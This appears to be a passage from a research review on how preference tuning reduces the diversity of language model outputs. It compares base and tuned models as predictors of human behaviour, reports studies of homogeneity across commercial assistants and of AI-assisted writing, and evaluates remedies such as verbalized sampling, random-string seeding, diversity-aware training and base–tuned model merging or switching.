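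Tuning helped most on questions where people largely agree, by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and turned into a loss when the entropy of the human answers passed about 80% of its maximum (a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question). The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94, but Hu and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of questions, and disagreement predicts the benefit much less well for individual questions.

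Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help. Hu and colleagues found no meaningful gain from it, and *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that asking for explicit reasoning made the spread of simulated purchases match the human spread less closely. Stated percentages also depend heavily on the model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 airports. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations less than 13% of the time, so most of them must have been wrong about real travellers.

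### Differences between individuals

People can give varied answers even when they all think alike. If everyone has the same vague idea of the colour of "obligation", one person's two guesses will differ as much as two people's guesses. If people have different but settled ideas, each person's guesses will be closer to each other than to other people's. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used this contrast to measure conceptual diversity. On a score based on the gap between the two kinds of variation, people averaged 15.82. A second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the human answers, a statistical model estimated the probability that people hold more than one concept of the same thing at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

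The researchers simulated populations with ten small models, either by raising the temperature or by describing a different person in each prompt. No model came near the human score on colours, and only a few matched people on the second test. Preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without preference tuning, with some exceptions among the Gemma models. On the second test, preference tuning lowered the probability of multiple concepts by about 8 percentage points on average. Unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased diversity more than a description of a person did, so the added variety probably had little to do with how people differ.

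This study provides little evidence about base models, though. Almost all the models without preference tuning had already been instruction-tuned. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results for both tests.

### Predicting moves in long games

The largest comparison of base and tuned models as predictors of people used games. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions by human players. The models had to predict what a person would do next, whereas the models that West and Potts tested at rock-paper-scissors played the game themselves.

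The decisions came from four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller who may know whether a product is good recommends it to a buyer, over 20 rounds.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to deal with someone else.
- The repeated games are ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, or of a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes.

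For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game, and ended the prompt where the player's choice would appear. They then read the probability the model gave each possible choice. If a model gave "accept" 0.6, "reject" 0.3 and everything else 0.1, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6/0.9, or 67%. In each pair, the model whose predictions correlated better with the real decisions won. The last two rows of the table come from separate tests of single decisions.

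| Task | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people better in 213 of the 235 comparisons in the long games. For Olmo 3 32B in bargaining, the correlation was 0.44 for the base model and −0.14 for the tuned one, so the tuned model tended to rate acceptance as more likely when people refused. The base models' advantage was greater among larger models.

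The 235 comparisons are fewer than half of the possible 480. Shapira and colleagues left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed choices, or if both models predicted poorly. With no exclusions, base models won 380 of 480, a smaller but still large margin. Shapira and colleagues calculated a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that their main result is due to chance, but they treated the comparisons as independent, although 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and all the pairs predicted the same decisions.

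Prompt format explains only part of the base models' lead. In the main test, tuned models got their usual chat template and base models got plain text. When both got the same format, base models still won 5.0 comparisons per loss with plain text and 5.3 with the chat template. Changing the prompt's wording made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked the model to predict a participant's decision, and 100 of 106 when it told the model to be selfish.

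However, the base models needed a tightly structured prompt, which ended by opening a data field labelled "decision" for the model to fill in. With a looser ending such as "Answer:", the probability that base models gave to the allowed choices fell from about 90% to below 10%. A researcher who asked a base model in ordinary language for predictions might get nothing usable.

### Where tuned models predict better

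Tuned models won most of the comparisons on single decisions, though by smaller margins than base models had in the long games. They won 4.1 comparisons for each loss on 2,416 one-shot games, in which two players each choose once between two options. These games included about 93,000 human decisions, and tuned models led in all 12 types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Tuned models won 2.2 comparisons for each loss on 1,001 lotteries. Each lottery was a choice between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 or an 80% chance of $7, with smaller prizes otherwise.

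The long games showed a similar reversal in their first round, before the players had any history. Tuned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining margin is clearly larger than chance would produce. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, respectively. Because the lead changed within the same games, the reversal is unlikely to be just a difference between datasets. The change also counts against the idea that tuning simply damages a model's knowledge of people, because then tuned models would lose everywhere.

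### How people act and how they ought to act

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern using the social-science distinction between normative theories of how people ought to act and descriptive theories of how they do act. Raters reward answers they approve of, so on this account tuning shifts a model's predictions towards approved behaviour. This makes the predictions more accurate when people roughly follow the normative theory, as they often do in a simple one-off choice, but less accurate in a long game, where people bluff, retaliate against a bad offer or stop trusting a seller who has lied to them.

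To test this on the one-shot games, the researchers calculated each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Human choices correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models', so tuning did move predictions towards the equilibrium.

But the textbook solution and the behaviour raters approve of are different standards. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, whereas the paper says raters reward cooperative and fair conduct. The equilibrium result is therefore better evidence that tuned models have learned to give textbook answers than that they predict what raters would endorse. Shapira and colleagues note that one-shot games are common in training text, and that tuning may reinforce the standard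 answers to them.

Base models may do better in some long games simply because they are trained to continue patterns in text, and the prompt includes the player's earlier moves. Predicting that a buyer who has refused five times in a row will refuse again requires no understanding of trust. Continuing a pattern can't explain the bargaining result, because accepting an offer ends the game, so all the player's earlier decisions were refusals. The paper doesn't establish which feature of long games gives base models their lead.

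The human players were also facing language models, and they might have behaved differently against human opponents. In the first three kinds of game, the researchers who collected the data gave the opponent an ordinary name and didn't tell players it was a model. In the repeated games, they told players that the opponent might be a person or a machine.

A high correlation doesn't make a model's percentages accurate. Suppose people accept one offer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A model that predicts 52% and 48% correlates perfectly with those rates, but a simulation based on its predictions would accept the first offer far too rarely and the second far too often. The measured correlations were also below 0.5 for every model in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions. The base models'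 wins show that they better predict which offers people are likelier to accept, but not that they could replace human players.

The study may also have used the method that works worst for tuned models. It took its predictions from next-token probabilities, but the survey experiments found that tuned models do better when they state percentages. Even when the prompt asked the model to predict a participant's decision, the model had to name a single choice. A fairer test would ask each tuned model for the percentage chance that the player accepts, then compare the correlation and accuracy of those percentages with those of the base model's predictions.

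## Observations of released products and of people who use them

Most people use only the finished product, so researchers have also measured how similar released assistants' answers are and how using these assistants affects people's work. These studies can show how much sameness users encounter, but usually not whether tuning caused it, because they rarely include each product's base model for comparison.

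### Ten answers from one assistant

Zhang and colleagues ran their NoveltyBench test, which counts the distinct answers in ten tries, on 20 tuned models. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. In five sampled answers about the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. Its five rolls of an imaginary twenty-sided die were all between 13 and 17.

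Eight of the researchers answered the 100 hand-written prompts themselves. They named eight different cars, and their die rolls ranged from 7 to 20. As a group, they gave more varied answers than most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at the same university. But this compares eight people with one model asked repeatedly. One person would probably recommend the same car every time, and the researchers acknowledge that users may want this consistency from an assistant.

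Smaller models tended to give more distinct answers. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters, 3.25 with 9 billion and 3.03 with 27 billion. The most varied model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, averaged 6.74, but many of its answers were poor. It scored 2.81 out of ten on a measure that also counts quality, below GPT-4o's 3.27. The smallest Gemma 2 scored highest on that measure, at 4.63, but the reward model that graded quality was also built on Gemma 2 and may have been biased towards its style.

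### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether switching assistants gives more varied answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. The average cosine similarity between a model's own answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers warn that combining several models may therefore add little real variety.

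These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offer this only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues provide a stricter baseline by comparing answers with different ideas, which scored 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models score about the same. Some convergence remains against this baseline, since pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study score above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, of which 20% to 32% do.

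Counting how often models repeat an idea avoids the problem of interpreting a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them used a river. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the share was 90.2%. Someone looking for a fresh metaphor about time would gain little by switching to another company's model. But time is an unusually uniform topic. People have compared it to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also repeat the image often.

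Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers of 25 models to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If no two models resembled each other, all 50 would come from one model, and if the models were interchangeable, they would come from about 22. Different models therefore give similar answers, but answers from the same model still tend to be more alike.

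Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, investigated what those habits are. They compared 18 models on 279 requests, using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. For each measure they calculated

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model),

where the random distance comes from pairs drawn across all requests and models. N is 1 if answers from two models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs do.

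| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Overlap of word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. But the high N for embeddings partly reflects the same weak baseline, because most random pairs answer different requests. Switching models does add some variety in meaning. Answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from the same model when measured by embeddings, and 22% further apart when measured by sentence matching.

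A single similarity score can also be misleading because it doesn't match what readers notice. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Their ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with sentence matching. Their ratings of similarity in form correlated at only 0.14 with embedding similarity, which could easily be chance.

### Changes since 2023

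The choice of measure also affects whether different companies' models appear to be converging. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 ordinary requests chosen by Jiang and colleagues and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The average embedding distance between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the ordinary requests. The decline appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different selections of models.

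Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 and also found that the embedding distance between families fell, by 10%. But the distance measured by matching sentences, which tracks readers' judgements better, rose by 9.6%. The largest increase, 169%, was in how the models end their answers, which is little use to someone who wants new ideas. The evidence that companies' models are converging in content is therefore mixed. There is stronger evidence that each model is becoming more repetitive, since 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models showed answers growing more alike. The models' sizes and designs also changed, so the study can't identify the cause.

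In one part of the study that compares stages of tuning, the embedding distance between Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. This suggests that preference tuning can make different models more alike, but the Allen Institute for AI tuned both, so the result is weaker evidence about models from competing companies.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, since revised) found a more encouraging trend in factual writing. The researchers asked 27 tuned models about 155 topics, using 200 request templates such as "write me an essay about [topic]". Each model answered both with and without web search results in its prompt. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims with the same meaning. The score for each topic is the effective number of claims.

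Over about three years, the score generally rose from one version to the next in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, though not in Qwen. Every system still scored below a simple web search. The best, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the first 40 web pages that Google returned. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample captured less of the range available on the web. Adding search results to the prompt raised the models' scores by about 657 on average.

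This rise is compatible with models repeating themselves more. Wright and colleagues counted claims across 200 different requests, whereas Jiang and Qiu and their colleagues sampled the same request many times. A model could repeat itself on each request and still cover many facts across all 200. The score also counts false claims. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones. Wright and colleagues think this may be because larger models memorise more, but smaller models may also invent more.

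The range of claims varied by country. For eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language. The models covered significantly more of the range of claims on the English pages for five of these countries, and did not favour the local-language pages for any. All the requests were in English, so the results may differ for requests in the local language.

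### Groups of models and groups of people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave short creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Their main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer, to avoid exaggerating the similarity by including closely related models. The table gives the average embedding distance between members of each group.

| Test | Models | People |
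|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of up to 20 associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as the people, scoring slightly higher for originality on two tests and slightly lower on the word chain. But the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Five versions of Llama were about as varied as the models from separate developers (0.441 against 0.445, on a longer list of objects), so on this test using models from different companies gave almost no more variety than using different versions of one company's model.

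A check by Wenger and Kenett suggests that phrasing contributes to the gap, although they attribute it to what the models say. The gap halved when they kept only one-word uses, with distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Some of the people recruited online may also have used AI, which would probably make the human answers less varied. Human answers collected before chatbots became common gave broadly similar results.

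### Better stories that resemble each other

The effect on people's own work has to be considered separately, because a writer can ignore or change a suggestion. In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

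Access to one idea from GPT-4 raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers who had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test gained most, while the highest scorers gained little. But the stories also became more similar to others written under the same conditions, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small, about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories. The stories also became more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers were anchoring on them.

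An assistant can improve each writer's story while making the stories more alike, because quality is judged one story at a time and similarity is judged across the whole collection. Suppose ten writers each have a different idea, and readers would rate every story 5 out of 10. An assistant then offers each writer one of three ideas that would earn a 7. If all ten accept, every story improves, but the collection contains three ideas instead of ten. A writer who refuses adds one more idea to the collection, but their story scores two points lower. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. Each rater in their experiment read only six stories, so a plot could seem novel even if many other writers had used it.

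Later studies mostly found effects in the same direction. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference paper on this analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect size of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a random score from the AI-assisted group would indicate more similarity than one from the unaided group about 59% of the time. The effect was stronger when the task limited the range of suitable ideas, and it may persist after people stop using AI.

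The gain for individuals looks somewhat larger. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* combines 44 studies and reports an effect of 0.54 on creative performance (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.81). Non-experts gained more than experts, just as weaker writers gained more in the story experiment. The estimate may be too high, because there were signs in the analysis that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

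*AI与人* ("AI and people"; Liu Xia, 2026), a newspaper article based on a feature in *Nature*, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific papers. The analysis found that after ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers, and the papers became more alike in content and style. Evidence from everyday use like this is harder to interpret, because other changes in science over the same period could have contributed. The article also quotes researchers who doubt that the sameness will last, partly because people have begun to avoid phrases that sound like AI.

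Nearly all these experiments gave people a tuned assistant, so they can't show whether a base model would have the same effect. Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024) is an exception. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less diverse than essays written alone, while essays written with GPT-3 were not. The difference came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and people's own sentences were no less varied. This is the most direct evidence that writing with a base model can reduce diversity less than writing with a tuned one, but it comes from one pair of models that are several generations old.

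## Trials of remedies: can one model be both reliable and varied?

If developers could restore a tuned model's variety without losing its quality, they would have less reason to keep a base model for their users. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured the gap a remedy has to close. They had Llama 3 8B answer each of a set of open-ended chat requests ten times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and scored the answers' quality with a reward model.

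| Llama 3 8B | Distinct groups in ten answers | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Tuned model | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the tuned model scored 5.95 times as high on quality. The quality ratio depends on where the reward model's scale starts, so it doesn't mean that the tuned answers were six times as good. Many of the base model's eight groups probably consisted of bad answers, so a remedy doesn't have to reach 8.13 groups, but the answers it adds have to be good.

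### Changing how tokens are drawn

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, and within the normal range it can increase variety without an overall loss of quality. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba sampled eight answers to each NoveltyBench prompt from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Raising the temperature from the recommended 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average number of distinct answers from 4.70 to 5.57, and a score that also counts quality rose from 5.17 to 6.03. Higher settings are less useful, since quality falls sharply above 1 and much of the added variety is in wording. On school mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature lowered accuracy without adding meaningful variety.

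Many developers can no longer use this remedy on the newest models. Setting the temperature can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 also rejects any non-default value. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* only recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0, but the later Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any other value, and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation now tells developers to remove the setting from their requests. OpenAI's restrictions vary by model. In *GPT-5 models*, a post on the company's forum, a developer reported an error message that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default, while a user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning is switched off.

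People who run a model themselves can also change which tokens it can choose from. *XTC* (2026) tests a sampler that sometimes excludes the model's top choices. Two judge models found no change in the overall quality of Gemma 3 27B's creative writing, and one found more varied vocabulary. But the test used only 24 pairs of texts, so it could easily have missed a small loss of quality.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

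Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, so it works even when a developer can't set the temperature. The user asks for several answers and a probability for each. For example, a user might write, "Suggest five opening lines for a story about a bear, with a probability for each. Pick them from everything you might write, including unlikely lines." Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who developed the method, reason that a tuned model asked for one joke gives its single most likely joke, but its most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. Asking for less likely answers makes the set more unusual.

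On poems, stories and jokes, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding distance of ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

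An independent test suggests that the probabilities aren't always useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gave GPT-4o simple questions with many valid answers and asked for up to 100. A plain request for many answers reached 93% coverage, compared with 78% for the original verbalized prompt and 87% for a reworded version. With Llama 8B, the reworded version did slightly better than the plain request (94% against 92%).

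The evidence on quality is mixed too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say the method preserves quality, but also report that the standard version lowers it somewhat, especially in smaller models. Versions that add step-by-step reasoning or spread the request over several turns improved quality in larger models.

The extra variety can still improve training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompting method, then fine-tuned three small models on the questions and worked solutions. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions from ordinary prompts lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions requested as a plain list raised it to 34.3%. Questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%, and those from its several-turn version raised it to 37.5%.

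These gains depend partly on the model having its earlier answers in context while it writes the next one, so separate users who each take the first answer may still get nearly the same one. To vary the answers across users, a program would have to pick one at random from each list, and the lists would also have to differ.

### Choosing with a random string

*String Seed of Thought* avoids that problem because independent requests can produce different choices. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and use it to choose an answer. Suppose the model has to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and writes "k7Q". The standard character codes, 107, 55 and 81, add up to 243. The last digit is 3, so if the digits 0 to 6 stand for A, the answer is A.

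The method works because small biases in the characters tend to cancel out. Suppose each character's code is even 60% of the time, and the characters are independent. With n characters, the chance that the sum is even is

(1 + 0.2ⁿ) / 2.

With one character this is 60%, but with three it is 50.4%. The characters that real models generate aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a different way of converting the string can still work with some dependence.

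They asked five models for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's error was exactly that of a model that always answers tails. The random string cut this error by 92%, to about five times the error of an ordinary software random-number generator. With the random string, DeepSeek-R1 did as well as the generator. It also broke roughly even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that exploit patterns.

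For most open-ended requests, which have no fixed set of options, DeepSeek-R1 listed candidates and used the string to choose one. For creative requests, it usually built a template and used the string to fill in the details. The method produced 6.19 distinct answers out of eight on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.57 at a temperature of 1.0 and 5.63 when the researchers reworded the prompt each time. Its score on the measure that also counts quality was 5.92, slightly below the 6.03 at a temperature of 1.0, so its advantage over an ordinary temperature increase is modest. On a larger set of real chat requests, the method raised the number of distinct answers from 3.39 to 5.25, but the researchers didn't try higher temperatures there.

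Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't do the arithmetic. Some larger models take shortcuts, such as using only the string's first character, which brings back the bias. The string also can't select an idea that isn't on the model's list.

### Rewarding variety during training

Training can make variety the default, so that users don't need special prompts. Standard methods score each answer individually, whereas Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING) also compares it with other answers to the same prompt. As Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues explain in *Creative Priming* (2026), one update has five steps:

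1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. A classifier sorts the answers into sets with the same meaning.
3. Each answer gets a distinctness score, which is the share of the other answers that fall outside its set.
4. The program multiplies this score by the answer's quality score to get the reward.
5. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result (the advantage) more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

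Suppose a model writes eight metaphors about time, of which five compare it to a river, two to a thief and one to a kettle. The last column shows what the advantages would be if only quality counted.

| Metaphor | Number | Quality | Distinctness | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 5 | 0.9 | 3/7 | 0.39 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Thief | 2 | 0.8 | 6/7 | 0.69 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
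| Kettle | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | +1.4 | −2.1 |

DARLING makes the model choose rivers less often, whereas ordinary training would make it choose them even more. As rivers become less common, their distinctness score rises and this effect weakens. Because DARLING multiplies the scores, a worthless answer gets no reward, however unusual it is.

Diverse Preference Optimization applies a similar idea to DPO. According to Sumita and colleagues, it builds preference pairs that favour varied answers and penalise repetitive ones. It changes only the choice of pairs, not the learning algorithm, but like DARLING it requires access to the model's weights and another round of training.

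GX-Chen and colleagues propose a reward correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It follows from the formula for the optimum, in which equally rewarded answers keep their reference proportions. MARA picks a good answer that is already common, the anchor, and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until the optimum makes them equally probable. For an anchor a and another good answer y, the new reward is

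R′(y) = R(a) + β ln[π_ref(a) / π_ref(y)].

In the earlier fruit example, the reference model gave apple a probability of 0.30, mango 0.15 and fig 0.05, and each fruit earned a reward of 1. With apple as the anchor and β = 0.05, mango's reward becomes 1.035 and fig's 1.090. The optimum then gives each fruit a third of the probability, so the effective number of answers rises from 2.45 to 3. MARA can therefore make a model more varied among good answers than its reference model, which a perfectly enforced KL penalty cannot do.

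GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But the formula evens out the probabilities of whole texts, not of ideas, so a plot the model can tell in more ways would still come up more often.

Changing the KL penalty is another option, though forward KL doesn't reliably prevent collapse. A more flexible approach, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to Slocum and colleagues, starts from the fact that reverse KL combines two things: a bonus for spreading probability out (entropy) and a pull towards text the reference model finds likely. Giving these separate weights, a for entropy and b for the pull, changes the optimum to

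π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(R(y)/a).

When a is twice b, the three equally good fruits get probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, the same as sampling at temperature 2. If b stays fixed, a larger a also weakens the effect of the reward, so worse answers become more common. The right setting therefore depends on how large the differences in quality are.

Albalak and colleagues argue that directly rewarding a model's creative answers has limits, because it makes those same answers more likely to recur. They instead train a second model to write a short note for each prompt that steers the answering model, which they leave unchanged. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and counted those that were high in quality, distinct from one another and unlike the original model's usual answers. The notes produced 22.8 such answers, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two directly trained models, one of them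 trained with DARLING. The comparison somewhat favours the notes, because only their training rewarded distance from the usual answers.

The notes also worked on four commercial models that were not used in the training. These models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers as before, and quality rose by 0.5% to 4.6%. If other researchers can reproduce this, a small open model could be used to make a large closed model's answers more varied.

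### Fine-tuning on the spread of human answers

When developers know how varied the answers should be, they can train a model to match that spread. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han published in September 2026, tests this on surveys and computer programs. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt are the same, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

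The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large surveys. Three of the four began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. For programs, the researchers measured structural similarity instead of counting exact matches. The ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning moved both the high and the low ones towards 1. These figures, however, exclude outputs that the researchers' software couldn't parse as programs.

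They also prove that the model's rate of coincidence differs from the human rate by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. If that divergence is 0.01, the rates differ by at most 0.1. So a model that learns the human distribution closely enough can't remain badly collapsed.

The ratio measures only the amount of variety. If 60% of people say yes and a model says yes 40% of the time, two human answers agree 52% of the time, and so do two model answers. The ratio is then 1, the ideal value, even though the model favors the opposite answer. The remedy also needs many human answers to similar prompts, which exist for surveys and programming exercises but rarely for the questions people ask a chatbot.

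### Merging the two models

Anyone who has the weights of both the base and tuned models can combine them without further training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Sumita and colleagues joined the lower layers of a tuned model, those nearest the input, to the upper layers of its base model. The merged model is the same size as the originals, so it takes no more computation to run. Moving the split changes the balance between the tuned and base models.

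The researchers tried every split in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Almost every merged model gave answers with more varied meanings than the tuned model's. On translation and summarisation, merging usually gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than changing the temperature. In Llama 2, quality generally rose as they used more tuned layers. The Qwen2.5 results are harder to interpret because the tuned model did worse than its base model. This was probably because they tested it without a chat template.

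The evidence is less clear on which layers should come from the base model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores a chosen block of a tuned model's layers to their earlier state. On questions with many valid answers, this produced more variety than restoring the same number of layers at either end of the stack, and the answers were still mostly correct. This result counts against always taking the upper layers from the base model. The gain in diversity also held when the models used verbalized sampling, so developers can combine the two remedies.

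### Switching between models during an answer

Wang and colleagues kept the two models separate and switched between them as they wrote. Their best rule works as follows:

1. If the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, the base model writes the next token.
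3. In all other cases, the tuned model writes it.

The method switches between models only at word boundaries. When asked for a holiday destination, the base model might give its most likely place a probability of only 0.2. Because this is below a threshold of 0.5, the base model would choose the place, and the tuned model would write most of the predictable words around it. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text. The method reverses "nudging", an earlier approach in which the tuned model takes over when the base model is uncertain.

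Wang and colleagues compared methods over a range of settings, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. In the table, "area" is the area under a method's curve of diversity against quality, and "best trade-offs" is the method's share of the points that no other method beat on both diversity and quality. The figures are averages over three sets of tasks.

| Method | Area, wording | Area, meaning | Best trade-offs, wording | Best trade-offs, meaning |
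|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Tuned model | 0.269 | 0.104 | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Switching | 0.445 | 0.360 | 24.9% | 40.5% |

Switching did best on diversity of meaning by both indicators. The tuned model had more of the best trade-offs on diversity of wording, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to long, poor texts at high temperatures.

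Much of the improvement seems to come from having a base model at all. On NoveltyBench, random switching had an area of 0.409 on meaning, compared with 0.452 for the best rule, but provided fewer of the best trade-offs. Switching between two tuned models had an area of only 0.006.

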